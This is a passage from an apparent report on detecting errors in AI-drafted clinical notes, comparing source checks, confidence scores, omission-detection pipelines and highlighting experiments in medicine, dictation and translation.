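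Another reason for the lower scores on doctor-written accounts is that the doctors knew things that the available records did not contain. This probably affected the Reverse Probing data too. Treating Not Supported and Not Addressed as one verdict raised agreement to about 79%. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop if clinicians edit a model-written draft before the check, because they add what they know. Doctors would also find it irritating if software flagged their own additions, which is a reason to run the check before they start editing.

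This evidence doesn't directly show whether claim checking works better than a doubt score. VeriFact's agreement can't be compared with the AUPRCs for Reverse Probing because the texts and measures differ. Fox and colleagues describe a companion study in which language models read a transcript and a note and had to distinguish notes with added or altered content from clean ones. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing, but did much worse on missing content. Those scores are better than token entropy's on long texts, but they are for whole notes, so they don't show how well a checker would identify the wrong sentence.

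### Inference or invention?

Clinicians disagree about whether the source supports a statement partly because good notes contain inferences. In an example from Abridge's company white paper, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a doctor and patient discuss continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The note mentions diabetes, which nobody named but most clinicians would infer.

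Abridge therefore sorts claims into five levels of support. The diabetes and chest pain examples in this table come from the company:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Directly supported | The plan for a chest X-ray in the cough note |
| Reasonable inference | "Diabetes", from the talk of metformin and HbA1c |
| Questionable inference | "Osteoarthritis", from a patient who takes ibuprofen for sore knees |
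| Unmentioned | "Lungs clear on auscultation" in the cough note |
| Contradiction | "Denies chest pain", when the patient reported it |

A separate scale rates the likely harm from claims without direct support as minimal, moderate or major. The two scales are independent because a contradiction may be trivial and a questionable inference may put the wrong diagnosis in the record. Abridge counts subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose, among the most severe because they are hard to notice.

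The number of flags depends heavily on which levels count as failures. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is not the same as fabrication, and that studies of clinical notes have usually applied a strict standard that ignores the difference. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study by Vachhani and colleagues in which relabelling reasonable inferences as supported cut the flagged rate on the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. A buyer therefore can't judge how good a scribe is from either rate alone.

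#### Abridge's 97%

Abridge trained a model on more than 50,000 examples to detect unsupported claims. The company reports that this detector catches 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-4o catches 82%. The benchmark has over 10,000 realistic encounters and includes claims that Abridge altered to make them unsupported to varying degrees.

These figures are recall, the share of errors caught, and a detector that flagged every sentence would score 100%. Abridge gives no false-alarm rate, so a buyer can't tell what share of the flags would be right. If 1,000 note sentences contained 15 errors and the detector caught 97% of them, about 60% of its flags would be right if it also flagged 1% of the correct sentences. That share would fall to 23% if it flagged 5% of the correct sentences, and to 13% if it flagged 10%.

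The comparison also has limits. Altered claims may be easier or harder to detect than a scribe's own mistakes, and GPT-4o is a general model from 2024 that newer models have surpassed. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test. The result is a reason to ask Abridge for precision figures on real drafts.

### Should software repair an error or show it?

Abridge uses its detector to change the draft before the clinician opens it. The detector passes each doubtful claim, with its reasoning, to a second system, which can correct the claim, delete it, or dismiss the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says he has been taking Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the software replaces it with Lexapro.

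The case for this kind of silent repair is strong when the source clearly shows what the note should say. Here the patient's correction is on the recording, so the doctor has nothing to decide. A flag would take up the doctor's time and might go unread. Physicians in the simulated message experiment missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and fixing an error before the clinician sees the draft removes the risk that they will miss it.

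Automatic repair is riskier when the source neither supports nor contradicts a statement in the draft. Software might delete "Lungs clear on auscultation" because nothing in the cough transcript supports it. If the doctor did listen to the chest, the deletion removes a true finding, and that omission is harder to notice than a doubtful sentence on the screen. Flagging the sentence instead would keep the finding and let the doctor confirm whether the examination took place.

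False alarms can also do more harm when a system repairs sentences, because it may put an error into a correct one, while a false flag only wastes a few seconds. If a detector flags 5% of the correct sentences in the earlier example, the second system receives 49 correct sentences along with about 15 wrong ones. If it introduced errors into more than 30% of the correct sentences, it would add more errors than it could remove. Abridge doesn't report how often its corrections are right.

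Checking the repaired text again could catch some of this damage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that does this for answers to medical questions. It rewrites each claim that fails the check, retrieves evidence again and rechecks the claim, for up to three rounds. In a clinical note, a claim that still failed after the third round would be an obvious one to show the doctor.

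If the software repairs drafts silently and keeps no record of its changes, nobody, including the hospital, can see how often the first draft was wrong, how often the repairs were correct, or whether either rate changed after an update. Clinicians who see only repaired drafts may also trust them too much, though Abridge still expects them to review every note and says that no guardrail is perfect.

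The two approaches can work together. Software could correct a claim and record the change when the source clearly contradicts the claim and supplies the right answer, and show the claim to the clinician when the source is ambiguous or lacks the information. The Fox census found an aspirin allergy that had been invented where the answer was inaudible, so the transcript could not have corrected it. Deleting the allergy would have been safer than keeping it, but only asking the doctor could have supplied the missing answer.

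### What existing products show

Source links, such as Linked Evidence in Abridge's scribe, let clinicians check the draft against its source themselves. The scribe also has a separate keyword search that covers the whole transcript.

The clinician still has to choose what to look up. If each check took ten seconds, checking every sentence in a 29-sentence note would take nearly five minutes. Most clinicians will presumably look up only what seems odd to them, so they may miss an invented allergy or a halved dose that looks plausible.

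A link can make an error look right. Suppose a patient says Prozac, then corrects the answer a moment later. If the draft says Prozac and links to the first answer, the passage appears to confirm it, and a clinician who stops reading at the highlighted words will miss the correction. Abridge's instructions don't explain what the clinician sees when a claim is invented and has no matching passage. A statement that nothing in the transcript matches would be a useful flag.

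It is less clear whether any commercial scribe marks doubtful sentences for the clinician. Abridge's white paper and its Linked Evidence instructions describe neither a confidence score nor a mark on unsupported claims, though Abridge's detector produces the information needed for both. AWS's confidence values for transcript words and Microsoft's blue background don't mark doubtful sentences either. These documents cover only three companies, so another scribe may well do so.

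### How the reviewing instruction changes the flags

A language model that judges claims needs to be told what counts as an error. To measure how much that instruction matters, Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors under two instructions. An earlier search had proposed these possible errors in 115 of the notes in their census.

The strict instruction, used for the census, was to reject any error the model could justify rejecting. The lenient instruction was to apply the standard of an informal reviewer before sign-off and accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor, arguable or a matter of documentation practice. The model, transcripts, notes and all other settings stayed the same.

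| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Strict | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% |

Switching the instruction changed 902 of the 1,295 verdicts, all from rejected to accepted. Replacing the model with another company's made a difference of only 8.4 percentage points, and adding the second and third models made a difference of one point. A clinic would see an average of 8.9 flags per note with the lenient version and 1.2 with the full strict procedure.

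These percentages are shares of the errors a model had already proposed, not of all the sentences in the notes, so 79.0% is not an error rate. Fox and colleagues don't claim that either instruction is correct. But the experiment shows that a supplier could change the number of flags severalfold by editing a few sentences in the instruction, which the hospital never sees.

The kind of error flagged changes as well. Across all 5,898 proposed errors in the census, the strict reviewers accepted 32.2% of those about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about fabricated content, both of which a reader can settle by comparing the draft with its source. They accepted only 4.5% of those where the draft stated a plan or possibility as fact, which depend more on judgement. Yet some of the most dangerous errors in the census were of this kind, including the ECG listed as done before anyone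 had booked it. A strict checker may therefore be most reliable on doses and invented facts, and clinicians would still need to check for plans stated as fact.

The lenient reviewer accepted most proposals in every category. The difference is clearest for text under the wrong heading, where the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 88.5% in the sample. Such text is usually worth moving, but a flag on it looks the same as a flag on an invented allergy. With nearly nine flags per note, a clinician would need a severity rating like Abridge's to know which to read first. The lenient review did little to provide one, because it accepted low-importance errors almost as often as high-importance ones.

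### What should a flag reading "unsupported" tell the clinician?

Clinicians may not correct for a checker that flags too much. The two clinicians who checked samples of the Fox findings accepted all but one of the proposed errors they saw, including all 13 that the strict review had rejected.

Those 13 may have been real errors. Fox and colleagues drew them from failed proposals that the reviewing models had rated important, and a strict reviewer can reject a real problem because it is arguable. In a separate exercise, the same physician looked at ten rejected omissions and gave a verdict on eight, finding that none of the eight had been wrongly rejected. The two exercises used different samples, but they also set different tasks, so the physician's readiness to accept flags may explain part of the contrast.

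A clinician at the end of a clinic could find it even easier to accept a flag than these two did, since they had the evidence in front of them and were taking part in a study. If the flag reads only "unsupported", the clinician may delete a correct examination finding, a fair inference or a diagnosis that appears in an older note. The word covers all of these as well as inventions, and each needs a different response.

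A more useful flag would give the reason and the evidence:

| Sentence in the note | Flag |
|---|---|
| Lungs clear on auscultation | Not mentioned in the transcript. Did you examine the chest? |
| Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily | The transcript has up to two 500 mg tablets per dose. |
| Type 2 diabetes | Inferred from metformin and HbA1c. Please confirm. |

The first flag marks a sentence that only the doctor can confirm, so it doesn't imply that the sentence is false. The second lets the doctor correct the dose without searching for the passage. The hospital could leave out the third if it decides that reasonable inferences need no check.

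The two clinicians had full transcripts and still accepted almost everything, so better wording doesn't guarantee better judgement. A hospital could test this by flagging some sentences it knows to be correct and counting how often clinicians change them. The Fox exercise couldn't measure that because none of its items came from text known to be correct.

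## Which errors do both kinds of flag miss?

A doubt score picks out wording that a language model found hard to predict, and a source check picks out claims that the transcript doesn't back. Four classes of error can get past both. The invented cough note could contain all of them:

| Error | In the cough note | Why a doubt score misses it | Why a source check misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The penicillin allergy is missing | There is no word to score | There is no claim to check |
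| Consistent error | Every version has "lungs clear" | All the samples agree | The checking model may make the same assumption |
| Transcription error | The transcript has one tablet, not two | The draft follows its source smoothly | The draft matches the transcript |
| Changed doubt | "Possible pneumonia" becomes "Pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" is a predictable word | The transcript does mention pneumonia |

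### Omissions leave nothing to highlight

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to *One note in three* (the census of three scribes), tests whether software can notice a missing fact. The researchers needed notes with a known gap, and first considered notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations. But when models compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections.

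The researchers therefore had models list the facts in each transcript, repair the note to match the list, and then introduce one error into a copy of the repaired note. This produced 500 pairs of notes. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

They then had a language model judge the notes under eight designs, which varied whether the prompt asked about missing content, whether the answer was yes/no or a score, and whether the model answered once or eight times. The designs ranked the flawed note below its twin in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Ties count as half, and guessing would score 50%.

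A clinician has only one version of a note, with no repaired copy to compare it with. On single notes, the design that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the repaired notes. Asking the model eight times instead of once ranked only about four more pairs in a hundred correctly. An automatic search for better prompts found no improvement that held up on new consultations.

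The likely reason is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to look at. The remedy is to turn the question into a series of lookups, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" The researchers built this as a pipeline:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. There were about 39 per note in one test.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
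3. A judging model looks for each remaining fact in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The automatic search produced a single long prompt that instructed one model to do much the same thing. The prompt worked only when the model could reason before answering.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Repaired notes that it flagged | What the flag contains |
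|---|---|---|---|
| Best-ranking ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

The pipeline caught 39.7% of critical omissions, and the long prompt caught 58.9%. The prompt also costs much less, about 5 cents per note compared with 45. But its flag only indicates that the clinician should reread the note, while the pipeline's flag might identify a missing clindamycin allergy, which takes seconds to check.

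The software catches more omissions when it flags any absent critical fact than when it averages the lookups into one score for the whole note. In a test on 47 consultations, flagging caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while averaging caught only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average.

The pipeline resembles the procedure that built the test, so it may have had an unfair advantage. A cruder fact-by-fact method with different prompts ranked the pairs about as well, which eases this concern somewhat. A physician also sided with the pipeline on all ten notes where it disagreed with an ordinary judge, but the physician was one of the researchers. No outside clinician has confirmed that the deleted facts belonged in the notes.

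#### Omissions in real scribe notes

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no verified error. The long prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones, so thresholds set on the repaired notes produced far too many flags.

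With a new threshold, the long prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. If 15.4% of notes have an omission, as in the census, about half of the prompt's flags would be right. The true share may be higher, because the census used a strict standard and some of the "false" alarms may be real omissions. The pipeline's flags were often specific enough to act on. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them a flag named the fact that the census had found missing.

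Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the fact left out of one section of the note appears in another. Suppose the cough note's allergy list is empty, but the plan mentions avoiding penicillin because of a rash. A clinician who opens only the allergy list won't see the allergy. The pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind, and the long prompt caught four. Checking each section separately might help, but the researchers haven't tested it.

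A list of facts from the transcript also cannot reveal something that nobody said aloud. A fixed checklist could reveal such gaps by checking every note for expected content: allergies, medication and follow-up. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) advises clinicians to check particularly for omitted medications and psychosocial details, which could be the first items on such a list. The closest test in the omission study used a checklist of about 25 items that a model wrote new from each transcript. It flagged 67.7% of notes with omissions but also 50.9% of the repaired ones. A short fixed list might do better or worse.

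However, the fact-by-fact pipeline's overall score was worse at detecting added or altered content than any of the eight ordinary designs, because an invented allergy, for example, doesn't make any other fact disappear. A hospital that adopts the pipeline would still need to check for claims that the source doesn't support.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Repeated sampling misses a mistake that the model makes every time, and often misses one it makes nearly every time. Suppose a model gives the same wrong paracetamol dose 95% of the time. Ten independent samples will all give that dose about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and the semantic entropy will then be zero. More samples would reveal the occasional different answer, but the model can vary just as rarely when its usual dose is correct, so the score still wouldn't distinguish the wrong dose from a correct one.

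The invented examinations in the census may be errors of this kind. Fox and colleagues report that in the telephone call whose note described an examination of a rash, the clinician had said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Two of the three products invented examinations for telephone calls, which suggests that they tend to fill in the usual sections of a note. The census counted errors in finished notes, so it doesn't show how often a product would repeat the mistake on the same recording.

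The thumb splint that the doctor took back is closer to a direct example. Two products made the same mistake on the same recording, so one product may well repeat it on a second run.

The natural remedy is to check the draft against the transcript, whose contents don't depend on whether samples agree. There is some evidence that this works, since the models in the census found both the invented examinations and the splint. But they read the whole transcript, and a checker that retrieved only the passage about the thumb could have accepted the splint.

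Using a model from another company makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* replaced its GPT judge with a Gemini one in two designs. The Gemini judge did somewhat better on omissions in one of them, but the large performance gap between omissions and added content remained. Repeating a check with the same model helps less. The paper's judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time, and the pipeline's one false alarm in the 47-consultation test occurred in all three runs.

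Simple rules can catch some consistent errors without a language model. For example, if the appointment system lists a visit as a telephone call, a rule could mark any physical examination in the note for review. The rule would work however confident the model was, but somebody has to anticipate each error and write a rule for it.

### A faithful copy of a wrong transcript

A patient in England received an AI-written summary with a wrong diagnosis, according to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) by Healthwatch England, the country's statutory patient watchdog. The patient, who was also a healthcare professional, noticed the error and got it corrected, but found it traumatic to receive a false diagnosis and then be told it was a typo. Healthwatch does not name the condition or say which step failed.

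Two press articles describe what appears to be the same case, both retelling a report in the Guardian. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* gives the original result as "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. It attributes the error to the scribe dropping "null" in transcription. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* instead describes the tool as having reviewed a summary of an MRI scan. The two accounts leave the cause of the error unclear.

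The cause of the error determines which flag could have helped. If the doctor read the result aloud and the speech recogniser missed "null", the transcript would contain the wrong diagnosis, and a source check would find support for it. If "null" was in the transcript or scan summary and the language model dropped it, the same check could have found a contradiction.

#### Does the recogniser's confidence reach the note?

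A speech recogniser's confidence score for each word is useful because it comes from the audio, which the later checks don't use. But a plain-text transcript omits these scores. The language model receives "nebivolol" in the same form whether the recogniser's confidence was 0.40 or 0.99, and it can write a fluent sentence using a word the recogniser was unsure of.

Where a product has both word confidences and source links, as AWS's does, software could use the links to give each sentence a confidence based on its source words. If a sentence rests on three words with confidences of 0.98, 0.40 and 0.97, the average of 0.78 hides the doubtful word, so the sentence should take the lowest value, 0.40.

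Even then, the signal would miss some errors and flag others that don't affect the note. If the recogniser leaves out "null", the missing word has no score. The recogniser may also give a high score to the wrong drug name when two drugs sound similar. The Next Web reports that a scribe swapped a prescribed drug for one with a similar name. In the simulated test that Kuhn tabulated, most transcript errors never reached the note, so flagging every doubtful word would send clinicians to many passages that are already right.

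Replaying the audio is the most direct remedy, since the recording is the only record of the conversation made before the transcript. Abridge lets clinicians play the audio behind a passage. This catches an error only if the clinician suspects the passage, the product has kept the recording, and the words are audible.

Evidence that access to the source document improves review is limited. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that human reviewers in published studies caught from about 25% to 92% of errors. The low figures come from physicians who reviewed drafts without the source document, but the high figures come from easier tasks, so access to the source may not explain the difference.

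Patients can sometimes catch what software and clinicians miss, because they know what they said and which drugs they take. But the patient in the Healthwatch case had professional knowledge that most people lack. Healthwatch gathered its 44 accounts through a survey that people chose to answer, so the accounts show that patients find such errors but not how often.

### When "possible" becomes definite

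A doctor who says "possible pneumonia" may want an X-ray before starting treatment. If the note reads only "pneumonia", the next doctor may treat the patient without waiting for one. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often language models make this kind of change.

They collected 1,200 extracts and reports from hospital discharge summaries, radiology and pathology. Rule-based software found 9,184 medical statements with a word or phrase showing how certain the writer was. It sorted them into five levels:

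| Level | Example of wording |
|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of" |
| Probably present | "likely" |
| Possibly present | "cannot exclude" |
| Undetermined | "unclear" |
| Only something to check | "rule out" |

Three models from 2025 then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Without special instructions, they dropped 45% to 67% of the conditions. When a condition appeared, it kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In another 38% to 45% of cases, the models removed the uncertainty cue and stated the condition as definite. They added doubt in only about 1% to 2% of cases.

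The proposed remedy is to instruct the model to preserve uncertain statements. Here is the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries, converted to numbers per 100 statements in the source:

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to preserve doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Appear in the summary | 50 | 62 |
| Keep the original level | 23 | 39 |
| Become definite | 19 | 15 |

The instruction helped mainly by keeping more statements at the right level of certainty. The number of statements that became definite fell only slightly, and no combination of model, task and prompt preserved the level of certainty for more than about 63% of the conditions that appeared.

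These figures don't give a scribe's error rate, because the models worked from written hospital documents, and a newer model drafting from a conversation could behave differently. About a third of the statements were plain negatives, such as "no pneumonia", so the results mix lost doubt with lost negation. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged the software's extraction correct for about 82% of the statements they checked. Software also scored the models' output, so it may have counted an unfamiliar hedge as a definite statement.

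Clinicians also make tentative statements sound certain. In one note audited in the omission study, a clinician had recorded "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

A source check could catch these changes if it compared certainty as well as content. Du and colleagues tested part of this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign 500 statements to the five levels of certainty, and it was right 78.4% of the time. A checker would have to classify both the source and the draft. At that accuracy, it would get both right only about 61% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Gemini did best on statements that something was absent and worst on "possible", so such a check may be more reliable for a dropped "no" than for a shift from "possible" to "probable".

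#### How clinicians change hedges

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared drafts and final notes from two commercial scribes at University of California Health. They searched 62,811 pairs of note sections for 536 terms related to certainty, and their main analysis covered sentences that clinicians had reworded:

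| Hedging in the reworded text | Sections |
|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 52,920 |
| Only after the edit | 4,803 |
| Only before the edit | 3,135 |
| Both before and after | 1,953 |

Clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it. The researchers scored 3,440 sections as less certain after editing and 2,516 as more certain. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". About 90% of sections had no hedging-related rewording.

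This fits the idea that drafts sound too certain but doesn't prove it. The researchers didn't compare the notes with recordings, so an edit might restore doubt the doctor had expressed, add a new thought, or reflect legal caution. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. The word list also contained "or" and "if", which often express no doubt about a diagnosis, and it had far more terms for uncertainty than for certainty.

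The study shows that a hedge in a signed note can't be taken as the software's confidence, because the clinician may have added it. Clinicians added 10,381 hedging terms while rewording sentences and another 77,981 in sentences they inserted.

Hedges in an unedited draft are no better as a signal. If the doctor said "possible pneumonia" and the draft has the same words, the draft is correct and the software can assign it high confidence. If the draft has only "pneumonia", it wrongly presents the diagnosis as certain. Software that treated hedges as signs of low confidence would flag the correct draft and pass the incorrect one.

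The software should therefore show its signal outside the sentence. For example, a flag beside "Pneumonia" could read "The doctor said 'possible'", so the clinician can restore the original wording. The flag can disappear when the clinician signs the note, while "possible" stays in the record as the doctor's own judgement.

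## Do readers find more errors when doubtful passages are highlighted?

To measure how flags affect which errors readers catch, researchers have to give people drafts with known errors and compare reviews with and without flags. A limited search found one such experiment with clinicians, and it was small. More detailed experiments exist for dictated text, translations and computer code.

### What clinicians did with flags and references

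Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software that adds two kinds of flag to AI-written medical summaries. A red flag marks a summary sentence that the source probably doesn't support. A blue flag marks a source sentence that seems important but is missing from the summary. For the cough note, a blue flag would mark the patient's words about penicillin in the transcript.

The number of flags varied widely with the type of document. In notes drafted from doctor-patient conversations, the software put red flags on an average of 3.7 sentences per note and caught 87.5% of the sentences that a language model had labeled unsupported. Only 4.4% of all sentences had that label, so roughly 28% of the red flags were correct. The blue flags covered 15 of the 52 sentences in an average conversation. For discharge summaries written from many earlier notes, they covered 236 sentences per patient,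 or about two thirds of the source, which gives a busy clinician little help in deciding what to read.

Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, then carried out 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of the omissions when reviewing without flags and 60.3% when reviewing with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviews with flags took no longer than those without.

Bedi and colleagues give more prominence to another figure, a rise in "assisted" coverage from 50.4% to 79.0%. This appears to count every omission that either the clinician or the software found. If so, clinicians would have reported 79.0% of omissions had they acted on every correct blue flag. They actually reported 60.3%, so nearly a fifth of all omissions went unreported even though the software had flagged them.

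Reviewers who helped develop the flags may also use them differently from other clinicians. Because the 60.3% combines flagged and unflagged omissions, an improvement on the flagged ones could hide worse performance on the others. The result covers only omissions, so it doesn't show whether red flags help clinicians find unsupported claims.

Evidence on source references is even weaker. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had the hospital record for every patient and, for some, also had an AI-written summary with references to the notes it was based on.

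| | Record alone | Record and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Average time per patient | 10.3 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who had the summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They liked being able to check its sources, but the references were at the bottom. One suggestion was to show each source when the reader hovers over the text.

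The experiment tested the summary and its references together. To isolate the effect of the references, researchers would have to compare the same summary with and without them, and plant some errors that readers could find by checking the references.

### Highlighting in ultrasound reports

*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would highlight doubtful text for the clinician. During a scan, the physician calls out short findings such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1". A small language model, trained on the hospital's style of reporting, expands these into a full report in about a second.

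The confidence signal is the probability the model gave each token as it wrote. If the probability of a measurement, body part or description of disease falls below a set threshold, the software colours the passage so that the physician will check it. Hao and colleagues present this as a protection against automation bias.

Their evaluation tested the quality of the reports, not whether the coloured highlighting helped physicians find errors. They compared the system's reports with those of nine other models on 1,311 examinations and with physicians' reports on 144 cases. In a further blinded comparison, three specialists read 50 pairs of reports, each containing the system's draft and the physician's original for the same patient. They judged the two equally good in 72% of pairs, preferred the original in 16% and preferred the draft in 12%.

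An example in the paper suggests why that test would be worth running. A physician mentions an enlarged gallbladder, then gallstones, then a size of 8.6 by 4.6. The size belongs to the gallbladder, but a model may attach it to the stones. Because the model copies numbers the physician has just spoken, it may well give them a high probability even in the wrong sentence. The passage would then not be highlighted, although the report describes gallstones of an implausible size.

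### Dictation: a gain on marked errors and a loss on the rest

People have tried marking doubtful words in dictated text for more than twenty years. In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) highlighted suspect words and added a command that jumped to the next one. They reported that simple experiments suggested these functions could be valuable.

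Vertanen and Kristensson (2008), in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, looked separately at marked and unmarked errors. Sixteen volunteers at a university read short paragraphs and dictated them to a computer. The original text then disappeared, and they had to find the recogniser's mistakes in the transcript from memory. Clicking on a mistake corrected it at once, so the experiment measured only how well people found errors.

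Each person corrected 20 paragraphs of plain text and 20 in which red underlining marked words with low confidence. The less confident the recogniser was, the stronger the red. If it suspected that it had missed a word, the screen showed an underlined gap. The recogniser got 8.5% of the words wrong, and participants found these shares of its errors:

| | Without underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
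| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with confidence low enough to underline | 81% | 92% |
| Other errors | 82% | 71% |

With underlining, participants found significantly more of the errors that were underlined (*p* = 0.001). They seem to have found fewer of the others, though this is less certain (*p* = 0.085). The two effects largely cancelled out, and the overall difference in errors found was not significant. The difference in time was not significant either, with participants averaging 9.7 seconds per paragraph with underlining and 9.0 without. They clicked on correct words slightly less often when they had underlining, so they were not simply clicking on everything red.

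Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that participants trusted the underlining and stopped actively checking the other words.

The averages imply that the software underlined about 62% of the errors. If people caught errors at the rates in the table however many were underlined, underlining would help overall only if the software marked more than half of the errors. If it marked all of them, people would find 92% instead of 81%, and would still miss about one in twelve.

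Underlining would do harm if it marked far fewer of the errors. RadFlag, the sampling method for X-ray reports, flagged 28% of the wrong sentences from one model. At that rate, the share of errors found in the dictation task would fall from about 82% to 77%. This estimate is only illustrative, because the catch rates come from 16 people. The rates could also change with the quality of the marks, since readers who learn that the marks are nearly always right may check the rest of the text even less.

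#### Newer speech recognisers

Speech recognition has changed greatly since 2008, but a recent experiment also found no overall benefit from highlighting. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 36 students and researchers corrected transcripts of three German recordings. They edited while the audio played and could not replay it. Each corrected one transcript with no marks, one with about 4% of the words underlined and one with 13–21% underlined.

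Readers' corrections reduced the error rate by 47% with no words underlined, 48% with a few underlined and 45% with many. When few words were underlined, the odds of readers changing a word were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. When many were underlined, this difference was no longer statistically significant. Flagging more words therefore covers more errors but may weaken the effect of each flag.

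The results don't show separately how many marked and unmarked errors people corrected. But Kuhn and colleagues also tested how well confidence scores identified errors when nine current recognisers transcribed English recordings. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, only 41–55% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks covered 36–64% of the errors. By the arithmetic of the older experiment, the gain and loss from marking at that accuracy would roughly cancel out. This may explain the lack of benefit, though participants' need to keep up with the audio may also have mattered.

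Confidence scores can also guide attention without a visible mark. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) had a computer read transcribed text aloud and slow down where the recogniser's confidence was low. Listeners detected errors 12% better, in relative terms, than when the computer read everything slowly, and they needed 11% less time. A scribe that plays back parts of a recording could do the same, although reading a note is usually faster than listening to it.

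### Translation: a direct test of near-perfect marks

Professional translators often edit a machine's draft, which makes their work similar to a clinician's review. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, gave 24 of them machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts, 64 texts in all. Half worked from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. Each translator saw one of four displays:

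- no highlights
- highlights where the translation model's probabilities varied most over ten runs
- highlights from a separate model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights on words that at least two of three other translators had changed

The last display comes close to perfect highlighting, since it is based on what other professionals corrected in the same text.

The researchers planted 13 serious errors, for example by negating a statement or altering a number. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than those without. Only the highlights based on the model's own uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages. Most translators said afterwards that highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which is a reason not to judge flags by users' opinions alone.

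Effects on the unhighlighted text differed between the two languages. The table compares translators who saw the near-perfect highlights with translators who saw the same text without highlights. The figures for unhighlighted text were calculated from ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

| Share of text changed | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the highlights, when hidden | 18% | 28% |
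| Inside the highlights, when shown | 37% | 26% |
| Outside the highlights, when hidden | 3% | 11% |
| Outside the highlights, when shown | 8% | 6% |

Italian translators who saw highlights changed more of both the highlighted and the unmarked text than colleagues who worked without highlights. Dutch translators who saw highlights changed about as much of the highlighted text as their colleagues did, but only about half as much of the rest. The Dutch result fits the idea that unmarked text reassures readers, but the Italian result contradicts it. Only three translators worked with each display in each language, so individual habits could account for much of the difference. Translators also often make changes to improve style, so the Dutch translators who changed less of the unmarked text may not have missed anything important.

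Near-perfect highlights reduced the errors left in the Italian translations, but the differences in Dutch were smaller. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those with highlights worked more slowly on medical texts than they did without them, some taking twice as long, while the same proportion worked faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that the terminology in a highlighted medical phrase can take a while to check, while a highlighted problem of style is quick to fix. If so, even a correct flag can slow down a reader who has to look something up.

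#### Highlights that show both sides of a difference

A flag can make that check easier by also showing the conflicting words in the source. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) tested this on translated sentences. The software deletes corresponding phrases from a sentence and its translation, and measures how much more similar the remaining texts become. It then highlights the pair of short phrases whose removal increases the similarity most. These highlights resemble a source check more than a doubt score, because they come from comparing two texts.

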